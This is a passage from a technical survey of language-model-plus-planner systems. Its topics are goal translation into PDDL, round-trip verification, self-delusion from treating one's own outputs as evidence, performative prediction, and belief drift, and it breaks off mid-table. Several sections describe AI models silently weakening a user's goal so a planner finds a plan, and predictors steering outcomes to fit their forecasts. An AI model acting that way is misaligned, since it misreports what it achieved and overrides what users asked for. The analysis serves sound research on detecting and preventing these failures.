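Sometimes a model should refuse to translate a request because the planning domain cannot express it. Balyo and colleagues gave models requests of this kind, including "eliminate a bot with a shotgun". The domain could represent eliminating a bot but not the weapon used. The nearest formal goal, eliminating a bot by any means, is well formed and easy to solve. Other inexpressible requests set time limits or asked the player to jump ten times.

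The models usually refused to write goals that PDDL could not express, but this depended on the prompt. The prompt listed reasons why a goal might be inexpressible and instructed the model to begin its answer with "Goal cannot be expressed" when it was. With an earlier prompt that lacked these examples, models had often written a goal anyway. With the later prompt, each model wrongly refused at most three goals that PDDL could express.

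The division between the two groups is also partly a matter of judgement. Balyo and colleagues counted "collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" as expressible. A goal condition can require the 40,000 resources, but speed depends on the planner's cost measure, which is not part of the goal condition.

Planner feedback would not have caught any of the wrongly translated goals that were solvable. It could also make matters worse. When the model refuses to translate a goal, the planner has no problem to solve, and a loop that treats this as a failed attempt will prompt the model again. The easiest way for the model to comply is to drop whatever PDDL cannot express. A safer design would count a refusal as a valid result and send it to the user.

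### Round-trip checks

If no reference translation exists, a system can test whether the meaning survives a journey into the formal language and back. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, do this as follows:

1. A language model translates an English rule into a logical formula.
2. A separate call translates the formula back into English without seeing the original.
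3. Another call translates the new English version into a second formula.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are logically equivalent.

If they are not, a language model looks for the first step that changed the meaning. The system repairs that step, reruns the later steps and checks again, for up to three rounds.

Claude Opus 4.6 produced equivalent formulas for 44.7% of 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code without repair and 85.3% with targeted repair. Restarting after each failure achieved 64.7%. For GPT-5.2, targeted repair was no better than restarting, because the model attributed the failure to the first translation in 83% of cases. GPT-5.2's share of equivalent formulas rose from 82.7% to 90.7% when Claude diagnosed the failures and GPT-5.2 still did the translating and repairing.

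Equivalence shows that the translations are consistent, not that they are right. Suppose the model leaves out door A in its first translation:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Request | Bring the parcel to room B and leave door A locked |
| First formal goal | `(at parcel1 room-b)` |
| Back into English | Bring the parcel to room B |
| Second formal goal | `(at parcel1 room-b)` |

The two formal goals are identical, so the check passes. Comparing the request with the English version in the third row would reveal the missing condition. Amrollahi and colleagues made this comparison with a small language model, but did not use the results to guide repairs. Across all their tests, the model flagged a contradiction or an unrelated meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed the equivalence check and 29% of those that failed. The model makes mistakes, so these are not exact error rates, but they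 suggest that passing the check is useful evidence but far from a guarantee.

The method would need an equivalence test for PDDL, such as Planetarium's, to work with planners. It would also have to start from the user's original words after every repair, because if it started from the repaired problem, it would be as likely to confirm a weakened goal as the right one. The user could also read the back-translation without knowing PDDL, and might notice that the door is missing.

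### Feedback from the environment

Solver feedback comes from a model of the world, which the language model may have written itself. Feedback from the environment comes from trying the plan, so it can expose a false model. PDDLego+ uses both, and they detect different mistakes:

| Repair | Planner's response | What happens when the robot acts |
|---|---|---|
| Declares the blocked corridor open | Finds a plan | The robot stops at the trolley |
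| Adds an action for locking doors | Finds a plan | The last step fails, with door A already unlocked |
| Deletes `(locked door-a)` | Finds a plan | Every step succeeds |

Environmental feedback is therefore good at correcting facts and actions, but it can fail to show that a goal has been weakened. In the last row, the robot meets no obstacle, so it has nothing to report. The environment would reveal the change only if something in it depended on the missing condition, such as an alarm on door A. Most offices lack the kind of signal that a game provides when it awards points for completing the original task.

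Feedback can also come too late. The robot unlocks the door before finding out that it can't lock it. An independently written simulator can catch an invented action before execution, and the faithfulness check by Zhang and colleagues did something similar by replaying plans under the reference rules. To detect a deleted goal condition, the simulator would also need the original goal.

### An experiment to separate correction from weakening

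The existing PDDL repair experiments do not separately test the delivery robot's problem, in which the formal goal is right but no plan exists. A result counted as a success only if the planner found a plan, so an honest report that no plan exists would have scored no better than a malformed file.

A better experiment would start with requests from people who also record what they meant. Experts would write a faithful PDDL problem for each request and then prepare three kinds of test case. In the first, the task is possible but the file lacks a necessary fact. In the second, the task is possible but the file contains a goal condition that the user never asked for and that makes the problem unsolvable. In the third, the file is faithful and the task is impossible. In all three, the planner would return the same message saying that no plan exists.

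Current models would then revise the files under four conditions:

- They receive the planner's message and an instruction to repair the problem.
- They receive the same message and instruction, with explicit permission to report that the task is impossible.
- They have this permission too, but cannot edit the goal or the actions.
- They review the file without any message from the planner.

The last condition is a control, because a model may lose a goal condition whenever it rewrites a file, even without feedback. Reviewers who did not know which condition produced each result would compare it with what the user had meant. They would count the planted errors the model fixed, the correct goal conditions it removed, and the false facts or actions it added.

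If the models removed correct conditions no more often after a planner's message than in the control, feedback would mainly be correcting translations, and there would be little reason to stop the language model from editing the goal. If they did so more often, but permission to report failure removed the difference, better instructions might be enough. If the difference remained even with that permission, the case for locking the goal would be much stronger. The cases with an unwanted goal condition would show the drawback of a lock, which is that the model has to ask the user to correct the goal.

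## How an agent comes to treat its own output as evidence

Beliefs can drift even when the planner reports no error. Suppose nobody knows whether the trolley is still in the corridor. The planner assumes it has gone, and the language model describes the plan in the log as "taking the corridor, which is clear". At the next update, the model reads the log and stores the corridor as clear, although no person or sensor has checked.

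This error is called self-delusion. The agent treats its own action, here a sentence it wrote, as evidence about the world. This is worse than counting a user's instruction twice, because the instruction was at least evidence the first time. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) traces the error to training on text by people who knew things that the text leaves out. For example, a porter who writes "take the corridor" has usually just walked through it, so a reader can reasonably infer that the way is clear. A model trained to predict porters' messages learns to make the same inference. When it later writes such a message without having seen the corridor, it infers from its own words that the way is clear.

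*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in the text, the model may treat Maxwell as the author, because people who name an author in the training text usually know who it is. Training a larger model on more text of the same kind would not help, since the inference is correct for that text.

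### Conditioning and intervening

The mathematics depends on the difference between seeing an action and taking one. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates this with a farm where the season affects both the rainfall and how long a sprinkler runs. Someone who sees the sprinkler running learns something about the season, but someone who turns it on does not, because the season had no part in that decision. Updating on an observed event is called conditioning, and setting a variable oneself is called intervening, written do(·).

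For an agent that imitates experts, the symbols are:

- θ is a fact that the experts knew and the agent does not, such as whether the corridor is clear.
- a is an action, and o is the observation that follows it.
- P(θ) is the probability of θ before anyone acts.
- P(a | θ) is the probability that an expert who knows θ takes action a.
- P(o | θ, a) is the probability of the observation, given the fact and the action.

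The probability of all three together is P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a). If the agent watches an expert, Bayes' rule gives

```
P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ' P(θ') P(a | θ') P(o | θ', a)
```

where θ' runs over all the possible values of the fact. If the agent takes the action itself without knowing θ, P(a | θ) no longer describes how the action came about. Some other probability Q(a) does, and it is the same whatever θ is. Q(a) therefore appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels:

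```
P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ' P(θ') P(o | θ', a)
```

The two formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), which represents the evidence an expert's choice would provide about θ. An agent that keeps this factor for its own choices mistakes them for such evidence.

### A prize on the left or the right

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and that experts, who have some idea where it is, point to the correct side 90% of the time. An agent that has learned from them points left for no particular reason. Conditioning on that choice gives

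```
P(left | a = left) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9
```

If it points left again, the result is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. If the agent instead treats its pointing as an intervention, the probability stays at 0.5, because pointing gives no information about where the prize is. The last row of the table adds a real observation, from a sensor that is correct 70% of the time and indicates that the prize is on the right.

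| What has happened | Probability of left, conditioning | Probability of left, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The agent has pointed left once | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The agent has pointed left twice | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| It has pointed left twice and the sensor has indicated right | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The delusion also reinforces itself. After pointing left once, the conditioning agent expects an expert to point left next with probability 0.82, so it will probably point left again and become even more confident.

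Ortega and colleagues simulated a longer case with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The experts, who know which is best, choose it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitating agent played three runs of 20 rounds with each method. When it conditioned on its own choices, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs, playing that machine 19 times in one of them. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines early on and was mostly playing the best one by the end of all three runs.

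Three runs are only an illustration, but the probabilities explain the result. Suppose the agent plays machine 3 and wins nothing. That loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were. But the conditioning agent also treats its own choice as evidence, as if an expert had made it. An expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best, so the agent doubles the odds instead and becomes more confident in a machine each time it plays it and loses.

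An agent can still infer something about what happens next from its own action. If someone placed the prize on whichever side the agent had chosen, the choice would determine where the prize was, and conditioning on the choice would give the same result as intervening on it. Similarly, a robot that unlocks door A may conclude that the door is now unlocked, but not that the user must have wanted it open.

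### From the description of a plan to a stored fact

The standard update rule for a belief state does not treat the agent's own output as evidence, and neither does CLIPS. In the POMDP formula, the action affects the result only through the transition and observation probabilities, and no term represents the agent's reason for choosing it. A formal core with such a rule avoids the mistake as long as it receives actions as actions rather than as evidence.

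The error can enter when a language model turns an action into a sentence and the core later receives the sentence as an observation. For the delivery robot, this takes four steps:

1. The planner chooses the corridor on the assumption that it is clear, although the real probability is 0.5.
2. The language model describes the plan, and the description goes into the log.
3. At the next update, the model reads the log to find out what is true.
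4. It treats the description as a porter's message. If porters send such messages nine times as often when the corridor is clear, the probability rises to 0.9.

Another round that repeats the description raises the figure to 0.99. If the core stores anything above 0.95 as fact, it now holds `(open-way corridor room-b)` with no evidence for it. A log entry that the corridor "is probably still blocked" can become a stored fact in the same way, and that false belief can then keep the user's condition on door A from being met.

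A description of a plan in the prompt probably influences the model's later choices. In grid-world experiments by Okcu and colleagues, editing the model's written reasoning redirected its choices much more than editing an internal representation linked to its decisiveness.

Giving the model a successful outcome and asking for the actions that led to it can cause a related error. A designer might prompt it with "the robot delivered the parcel and door A stayed locked" and ask what the robot did. In the records the model learned from, such deliveries mostly happened when the corridor was clear, so it will tend to write actions that suit a clear corridor, even if the corridor is now blocked. Ortega and colleagues explain that planning by conditioning on a desired outcome does not work in general because choosing a goal is also an action, so it provides no evidence about the world.

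### When the error cannot arise

Self-delusion requires a hidden common cause, something the agent cannot see that influenced both the experts' actions and what happened next. If the agent can see everything the experts saw, its own action adds nothing to what it already knows, and the two formulas give the same prediction. In a fully visible board game, for example, a model can safely condition on its own moves. The error also disappears if the experts chose without regard to the hidden fact, because P(a | θ) is then the same for every θ and cancels.

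Good observations reduce the error but don't eliminate it. If the sensor in the prize example were correct 99% of the time and indicated right after the agent had pointed left once, the conditioning agent would assign left a probability of 0.08 instead of 0.01. Ortega and colleagues think many practical tasks are like this. The error is dangerous when observations are weak or ambiguous and the agent can't get more, as when a delivery robot plans for a corridor beyond its camera's range.

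*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) explains that an imitator without memory acts at random wherever the experts relied on hidden knowledge. With memory, the imitator can infer the hidden fact from what it has observed, but it can also use its own past actions as clues, which makes the problem harder.

### Marking what the agent produced

The most direct remedy is to record where each entry came from and have the update rule treat the agent's own entries as interventions. Animals seem to do something similar. When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then discount sensations the movement caused. This may be why people cannot tickle themselves. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) points out that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have no separate controller that sends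 such copies.

A coupled system can keep the marks in the core's own records:

| Entry in the log | Source | What the core should do |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detects a trolley in the corridor | Sensor | Update its belief about the corridor |
| The robot unlocks door A | Agent's action | Record that the door is unlocked, and infer nothing about the reasons |
| "Taking the corridor, which is clear" | Model's description of a plan | Leave its beliefs unchanged |
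| "Fine, use the corridor" | User, after reading the description | Update only if the user could have seen the corridor |

The user's reply is the hardest entry to handle because it comes from outside the system but may just repeat what the model told the user.

A label in the prompt may not be enough, because its effect still depends on how the model interprets it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked the small model Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again. When the prompt displayed the model's first answer and no new information, the model never changed its answer, and its confidence was on average 0.21 too high. When the answer was hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the displayed answer to another model,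 so identifying the answer as the model's own had increased its confidence.

Self-delusion alone does not explain this result, because it would make another author's answer at least as persuasive as the model's own. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models have a drive for self-consistency. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may differ. The practical lesson is still to use ordinary code to remove the model's descriptions from the evidence, rather than ask the model to discount them.

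### Training with counterfactual signals

Developers can also train the error out of the model. Ortega and colleagues propose a scheme with two kinds of teaching signal. The training program draws a hidden fact and reveals it to an expert but not to the agent. It then repeats these steps:

1. The agent states a probability for each action the expert might take.
2. The agent picks an action from those probabilities, and this action goes into its memory and affects the task.
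3. The expert states what it would have done in the same position. The agent's penalty is −log of the probability it gave to that action. This is the counterfactual signal, because the expert's action never takes place.
4. The task returns an observation, and the agent's penalty is −log of the probability it gave to that observation. This is the factual signal.

In the prize example, an agent trained on recordings learns that experts who have pointed left once do so again 82% of the time. An agent trained with the counterfactual signal finds that the expert says "left" only half the time after it chooses left itself, so it learns that its own choices carry no information. Ortega and colleagues prove that with enough training and a flexible enough model, the agent's predictions match the formula for intervening.

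The difficulty is that the expert has to be present and know the hidden fact. Recordings can't replace the expert, because once the agent departs from a recording, it no longer shows what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the agent's action may come from a case with a different hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem. In a conversation, either side could say any word, so a language model would also need to learn how to treat each word both as its own and as someone else's.

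Training a model on the results of its own actions requires no expert. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the other five varied, and only the experts in the training data knew them. A small transformer trained on the experts' games learned that the lock opens after the last switch, and predicted the same when it was guessing. They measured the gap between its predictions and the truth with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. After further training on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures, the gap fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's predictions had become more realistic, but it opened the lock about as often as before, 17% of the time compared with 16%.

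The labels were essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model retrained on large amounts of its own text will only confirm its delusions. Retraining can correct the error or entrench it, depending on whether the outcomes in the training data come from the world or from the model. Douglas and colleagues expect the training that turns language models into assistants to reduce self-delusion, but they tested only small models on games.

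They also describe how an agent can misjudge itself. In a three-round card game, playing a diamond every time always wins, while starting with a heart wins half the time. Random players who start with a diamond seldom play diamonds in the other two rounds, so a model that imitates winning random players starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. It treats its first move as a sign that a poor player is choosing the moves. A robot trained on records of unreliable robots might likewise avoid a long but permitted route because it predicts that it will make a mistake on the way.

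Hidden knowledge can also come from a teacher. In on-policy distillation, a model writes an answer and a teacher, often the same model with the correct solution in its prompt, scores every word. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that the student picks up the teacher's certainty without its evidence. When the small model Qwen3-8B was trained with one such method, its accuracy on science questions rose from 31% to 49% and its average stated confidence rose from 90% to 97%. Because the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed, these figures show that distillation leaves severe overconfidence in place, but not that it creates it. When training replaced the stated confidence with the share of the student's own attempts that had succeeded, confidence fell to 38%, which was somewhat too low. Consistent with this, the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026)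 proposes that a teacher can safely use extra information if the student could reconstruct it from what it will see when deployed.

### Language models as active inference agents

Self-delusion leaves an agent with a false belief that a good sensor can still correct. But a prediction can also come true because the agent made it. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, perception and action both reduce prediction error, the difference between what an organism expects to sense and what it senses. Someone who expects to be warm and feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) describes action as fulfilling predictions.

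*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) applies the theory to language models. It treats training as perception, because training adjusts the model to predict text better, and the model's outputs as actions, because they end up on web pages, in other software, and in plans people carry out. The model does not distinguish its outputs from its inputs, which the paper compares to a psychiatric condition in which people cannot tell their own actions from outside influences.

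In 2023 the main difference from a living organism was that the effects of a model's outputs seldom returned to it. Kulveit and colleagues expected this loop to close in three ways, in order of increasing tightness:

- A model's published text becomes training data for its successor.
- Developers fine-tune a model on its conversations with users.
- A model learns continuously from its outputs and the replies to them.

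Once the loop is closed, a model could reduce its error by changing its beliefs or by changing the world to fit them. The related post *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* gives an example that involves no intention. A model finds a good way to explain a formula, people learn that explanation and write it down, and the next round of training reinforces whatever produced it, because that now predicts the text better. The post expresses confidence that outputs act on the world, moderate confidence that the loop will close, and only speculation about what follows.

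Tschantz wrote in reply to the post that the loop is in one sense already closed, because a model reads and writes in the same context window. This version matters most for a coupled system, where the loop can close within minutes and without any training. Suppose the language model predicts in the log that the robot "will leave the parcel at reception", and an update turns this into a sub-goal. The planner then carries it out, and the prediction comes true. Checking the log against the sensors reveals no error, even though the user asked for delivery to room B. This can happen without the model wanting its predictions to come true.

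This effect is a case of performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as prediction that can change the reality it describes, sometimes making itself true. One remedy is to ask for predictions conditional on an action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of an epidemic in which a forecast of many cases leads to social distancing that prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and many cases. No single forecast can be right, but a pair of forecasts, one with distancing and one without, can be. Similarly, the language model could give the core one prediction for the robot taking the corridor and another for it waiting, and leave the choice to the planner.

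### What has been observed since

Parts of the active inference account now have some support. In on-policy distillation, for example, developers train a model on its own outputs, but the corrections come from a teacher or a checking program, not from the model's effects on the world. Kulveit and colleagues also predicted that tighter loops would make models more self-aware. Their later work *The Artificial Self* (2026) claims, with some experimental evidence, that a model's picture of itself affects its behaviour. This claim differs from the prediction that models will learn to change the world to reduce their errors.

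That prediction still rests mainly on argument. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, also from 2026, restates it and illustrates it with examples. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes how a predictor might start to steer events even if nobody trained it to. For example, it might search among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score, or it might learn from historical data and then be used where it can influence the outcome.

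A controlled experiment could test for the effect Kulveit and colleagues describe. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a simple task in which a high prediction for one quantity makes the next quantity easier to predict, so a learner can do better by influencing what it predicts as well as by predicting accurately. A version for coupled systems could train a language model to forecast a robot's route, scoring it only on accuracy. The robot's planner would read the forecasts in one condition but not in the other. If the forecasts shifted towards routes that are easy to predict only when the planner read them, that would be evidence of the effect.

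## What experiments show about beliefs written by language models

A language model can put a false fact into the formal core without misreading anything, by recording something that is only likely as certain. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang and colleagues tested how models handle missing facts when planning in worlds they cannot fully see.

### Cautious and assumption-making designs

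One of these worlds, Coin Collector, is a grid of nine rooms with a coin in one of them. The model was told its location and which room held the coin, but not how any of the rooms connected. In some runs it also received ten statistics about the floor plans, such as that room 2 lies directly east of room 1 in 86% of cases. The other world is a household with five rooms, 15 pieces of furniture or containers and 15 objects. A typical task was to put a pair of slippers in the hall cabinet without being told where the slippers were. The model received no statistics here, but the objects were where common sense would suggest looking. Each world had 100 problems.

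A cautious agent uses only facts from the task description or its own observations. These are rarely enough to reach the goal, so it sets a sub-goal, such as entering an unexplored room, and extends the plan from there. An assumption-making agent guesses every missing fact, plans all the way to the goal, and replans when an action fails. Huang and colleagues built two versions of each agent, one in which the language model plans by itself and one in which it writes PDDL for a planner. When the assumption-making agent writes PDDL, it puts its guesses in the problem file alongside the facts it has observed.

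The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Flash in Coin Collector, with failed attempts and model calls averaged per problem.

| Design | Problems solved | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model plans, cautious | 100% | 0.09 | 4.43 |
| Model plans, assumes, no statistics | 99% | 2.69 | 3.68 |
| Model plans, assumes, with statistics | 100% | 1.51 | 2.51 |
| Formalizer, cautious | 100% | 0.29 | 4.91 |
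| Formalizer, assumes, no statistics | 100% | 2.89 | 3.90 |
| Formalizer, assumes, with statistics | 99% | 2.11 | 3.11 |

Nearly every problem could be solved either way, so the designs differ mainly in the number of calls and failed attempts. When the model had no statistics, making assumptions saved at most about one call per problem and caused 2.6 more failed attempts. When it had statistics, making assumptions saved nearly two calls and caused fewer failures than it did without them, though still far more than caution did. A mixed design, in which the model starts by making assumptions and becomes cautious after repeated failures, needed 2.90 calls and failed 1.09 times when the model did the planning and had the statistics.

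After a failed move in Coin Collector, the agent only has to try again. The delivery robot cannot relock door A, so an assumption that leads it to unlock the door could be much worse than a few extra calls. Huang and colleagues recommend caution when failures are serious or irreversible, but they have not tested this advice outside their two simulated worlds.

The cautious formalizer still let stored beliefs go out of date. With DeepSeek-Flash, it failed 1.59 times per problem in Coin Collector, and 1.52 of those failures came from a wrong location for the agent in the problem file. The model had usually copied the starting room instead of updating the location. In the delivery example, the file would still contain `(at robot1 store)` after the robot had moved into the corridor. A formal core would avoid this mistake if it applied the effects of each successful action itself instead of relying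 on the language model to rewrite the robot's position.

In the household, writing PDDL was a bigger obstacle than missing information. DeepSeek-Flash solved 98 to 100% of the problems when it planned by itself. As a formalizer, it solved 75% when it made assumptions and 63% when it was cautious, with more than ten failed attempts per problem in both cases. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B solved all the problems by itself but only 26 to 30% as a formalizer. Keeping beliefs in a formal language can therefore make them less accurate if a language model has to write them all.

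### How a likely fact becomes a certain one

To see how the models used the statistics, Huang and colleagues looked for connections in the problem files that the model had never observed. When the model had the statistics, more of these connections came from them, and it used the likely ones much more than the unlikely ones. The models therefore treated a connection that was 86% likely differently from one that was 16% likely, but once a connection was in the file, nothing showed whether it was 86% likely or certain.

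PDDL gives the model no good way to say that a fact is probably true. It normally makes a closed-world assumption, so any fact missing from the starting facts is false. Suppose the building's records show that the corridor is clear on 84% of mornings. If the model leaves out `(open-way corridor room-b)`, the planner treats the corridor as definitely blocked and reports that no plan exists while door A stays locked. If the model includes the line, the planner treats the corridor as definitely clear and has no reason to weigh the risk of a blocked corridor against the delay of waiting. The pressure to produce a plan therefore favours writing a probable fact as a certain one.

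The chance that at least one assumption is false grows with the number of assumptions. If a plan relies on three independent assumptions, each 84% likely to be true, all three hold only 59% of the time. The planner presents this plan the same way as one based entirely on observed facts. Some planners and notations can handle uncertainty, but Huang and colleagues point out that these need complete models written by hand.

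Writing a likely fact as true can still be a reasonable gamble. In Coin Collector, using the statistics reduced both failures and calls. Those statistics were exact because they came from the same 100 problems. The greater danger is that the file does not mark which facts are guesses, so it gives no basis for deciding which ones to drop first in a later update.

Some evidence suggests that statistics can override a model's observations. When Gemini had the statistics, its failed moves that contradicted a known connection rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem. It sometimes wrote a likely connection back into the file after seeing that the connection was not there. The other two models showed no such increase. The experiment did not include inaccurate statistics, so it may understate the harm when a model trusts general information too much.

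Models can also be wrong about what their actions do, which in PDDL would be an error in the domain file. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash a simulated robot arm that always missed its commanded position by the same amount. Agents that revised their plans only after failures solved at most 12% of these tasks, although some solved all of them when the arm was accurate. Their system, InfoSeeker, had the model make test moves to check its assumptions before planning. It solved 80% of the tasks with Gemini and 22% with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but testing an assumption before relying on it is still sensible, provided the test is reversible.

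### Keeping probabilities outside the language model

A more direct way to represent "probably" is to let ordinary code maintain a belief state. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, do this with a Bayes filter, which splits the POMDP update into two steps:

```
prediction:  p(s')  = Σ_s T(s, a, s') b(s)
correction:  b'(s') = O(s', a, o) p(s') / Σ_s'' O(s'', a, o) p(s'')
```

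The symbols are the same as in the POMDP formula, with p for the prediction, which accounts for what may have changed since the last update. The correction then accounts for the new observation.

For example, the delivery robot might be 90% sure that a trolley is blocking the corridor. If someone moves the trolley away with probability 0.2 each minute, the robot should be only 72% sure a minute later, before it looks again. Its camera then reports a clear corridor, which it does for 80% of clear corridors and 10% of blocked ones. Correcting for this report lowers the probability of a blockage to 24%. Without the prediction step, it would be 53%. An earlier version of Chattopadhayay and Halder's algorithm left out that step by mistake, so even a fixed update rule needs checking.

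At each decision, the language model receives only the resulting probabilities and a fixed description of the states, actions and rewards. Each call starts afresh, without the log of past actions and observations. The log is left out because two histories that support the same probabilities should lead to the same choice, but a model given the log may react to its length, order or wording. This rule also removes the route to self-delusion, because the model never receives its own earlier description of a plan.

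Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that an agent built this way bases its choices only on its belief state, but how good those choices are still depends on the language model.

The system was tested on the Tiger problem, a standard POMDP exercise. An agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger. It earns 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the other. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After a single reading, opening the door that seems safe is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, so the agent should listen again. If two readings agree, the agent can be 97% sure which door is safe, and opening it is worth about 6.7 points on average.

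GPT-4o played 40 episodes with each of three kinds of information:

| What the model sees | Safe door opened | Average number of listens | Average score, with later points discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest reading only | 80% | 0 | −12.0 |
| A summary of its beliefs, which it writes in words | 80% | 0 | −12.0 |
| Probabilities from the Bayes filter | 95% | 1.45 | 3.1 |

When the model kept its beliefs in words, it opened a door immediately in every episode, as it did with no stored beliefs. Given the filter's probabilities instead, it usually collected more evidence first. Chattopadhayay and Halder showed that its choices depended on these probabilities. When they removed the correction step, so that observations never changed the probabilities, the model mostly kept listening until time ran out and opened the safe door in only one of 25 episodes.

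The size of the advantage is uncertain. A separate run of the normal system opened the safe door in 84% of 25 episodes, with an average score of −9.2. GPT-4o is also much weaker than current models. Shao and colleagues found that current models could combine evidence almost exactly if they had information about how the reports were related.

On a larger task, breaking into a simulated network with 64 possible states, the filter did not clearly improve the score. The average was −2.8 with the filter, −5.4 with only the latest reading and 7.9 with beliefs in words, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. When different histories implied the same probabilities, the model chose more consistently with the filter than with beliefs in words, but no more consistently than with the latest reading alone. The planned comparison with two classical POMDP solvers, QMDP and POMCP, was not run because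 the budget was limited, so there is no evidence here for preferring a language model to a standard solver once the probabilities are available.

The filter also needs a correct model of the environment. Suppose the obstacle in the corridor is a broken cabinet that nobody plans to move, but the filter's model gives it a 0.2 chance of being removed each minute. After ten minutes without an observation, the filter's probability of a blockage falls from 90% to about 10%. This belief drift happens inside the formal core, without a language model. The Belief-State Engine alerts its operator if an observation is impossible under its model, but not if the model is merely inaccurate.

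In these tests, the simulator supplied every action and observation in formal terms. A delivery robot would need something to turn a camera image into "blocked" or "clear". If a language model did this and made a mistake, the filter would treat the wrong label as a real observation and apply its update formula as usual.

### Beliefs after long discussion and reading

A system that keeps no separate belief state relies on the language model to answer consistently as its context grows. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues tested this consistency by asking a model a question, giving it a task that filled its context with text, and then asking the same question again.

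In some tasks, another model argued with the model being tested for ten rounds about moral dilemmas or about whether to answer potentially unsafe requests. In others, the tested model read up to 80,000 words by or about political thinkers, or researched them on the web, and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The researchers also measured behaviour by having the model choose an action or a software tool that implied a position. The table gives the percentage of stated positions or choices that changed.

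| Model | Stated, after debate | Behaviour, after debate | Stated, after reading | Behaviour, after reading | Stated, after web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

The debate and reading experiments used different questions, so the difference in their results is not purely an effect of the task. GPT-5's 1.7% rate of change after web research suggests that it rarely changed its political answers at random. Web research may have had less effect because the research agent kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. When the other model used a single persuasive technique, such as presenting relevant facts, GPT-5 changed its position even more often, in up to 72.7% of cases.

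Geng and colleagues also tested which parts of the reading mattered by replacing the sentences most closely related to each survey question with a marker for deleted text. This did not consistently reduce the shifts. When Grok 4 read conservative texts, 90% of its answers shifted with the full text and 83 to 90% shifted with up to 200 sentences removed. It seems that the general slant of a long text can shift an answer even without the passages most related to the question. The test covered only ten questions and two models, so it gives only a rough idea of the effect.

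### Moral opinions and facts about corridors

These percentages are difficult to apply to planning. A sensor can check whether a corridor is clear, whereas a model may have good reason to change its view of a moral dilemma after ten rounds of argument, and the study counts that change as a shift too. The study also doesn't show that a model that changes its mind about gun control would forget that a door is locked.

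The results weaken the assumption that text affects a model's beliefs only when it contains relevant evidence. For example, a long log full of remarks about urgency might make the model more likely to conclude that the corridor is clear. These experiments did not measure that effect, and an explicit sensor reading in the log would probably limit it.

They bear more directly on the view that the language model should hold the goal, which relies on the model to judge whether the user would mind an unlocked door, or whether an emergency justifies opening it. These judgements are closer to the moral questions in the study than to questions about a corridor. If long discussion can change the model's answers, the same request might lead to different behaviour at the start and end of a working day, even if the user has given no new instructions.

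Evidence about ordinary facts is limited. *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares an agent's written record of its progress and resources with the true state of two simple simulated tasks. The record became inaccurate as the tasks went on, and keeping more of the earlier text did not help. But the agent used a model with only two billion parameters, and some resources could change without the agent seeing it, which would make any record go out of date. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would keep track.

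### The Martingale Score

Measuring belief drift usually requires knowing the truth or at least the correct update. The Martingale Score avoids this by testing whether changes in belief are predictable (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025, *Martingale Score*). It is based on Bayesian reasoning, in which an agent's present belief must equal the average of its possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each is. If an agent could tell that evidence would make it more confident on average, it should be more confident already.

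For example, the delivery robot is 90% sure that door A is locked, and its door sensor reads "unlocked" for 10% of locked doors and 80% of unlocked ones.

| Sensor reading | Probability of the reading | New belief that the door is locked |
|---|---|---|
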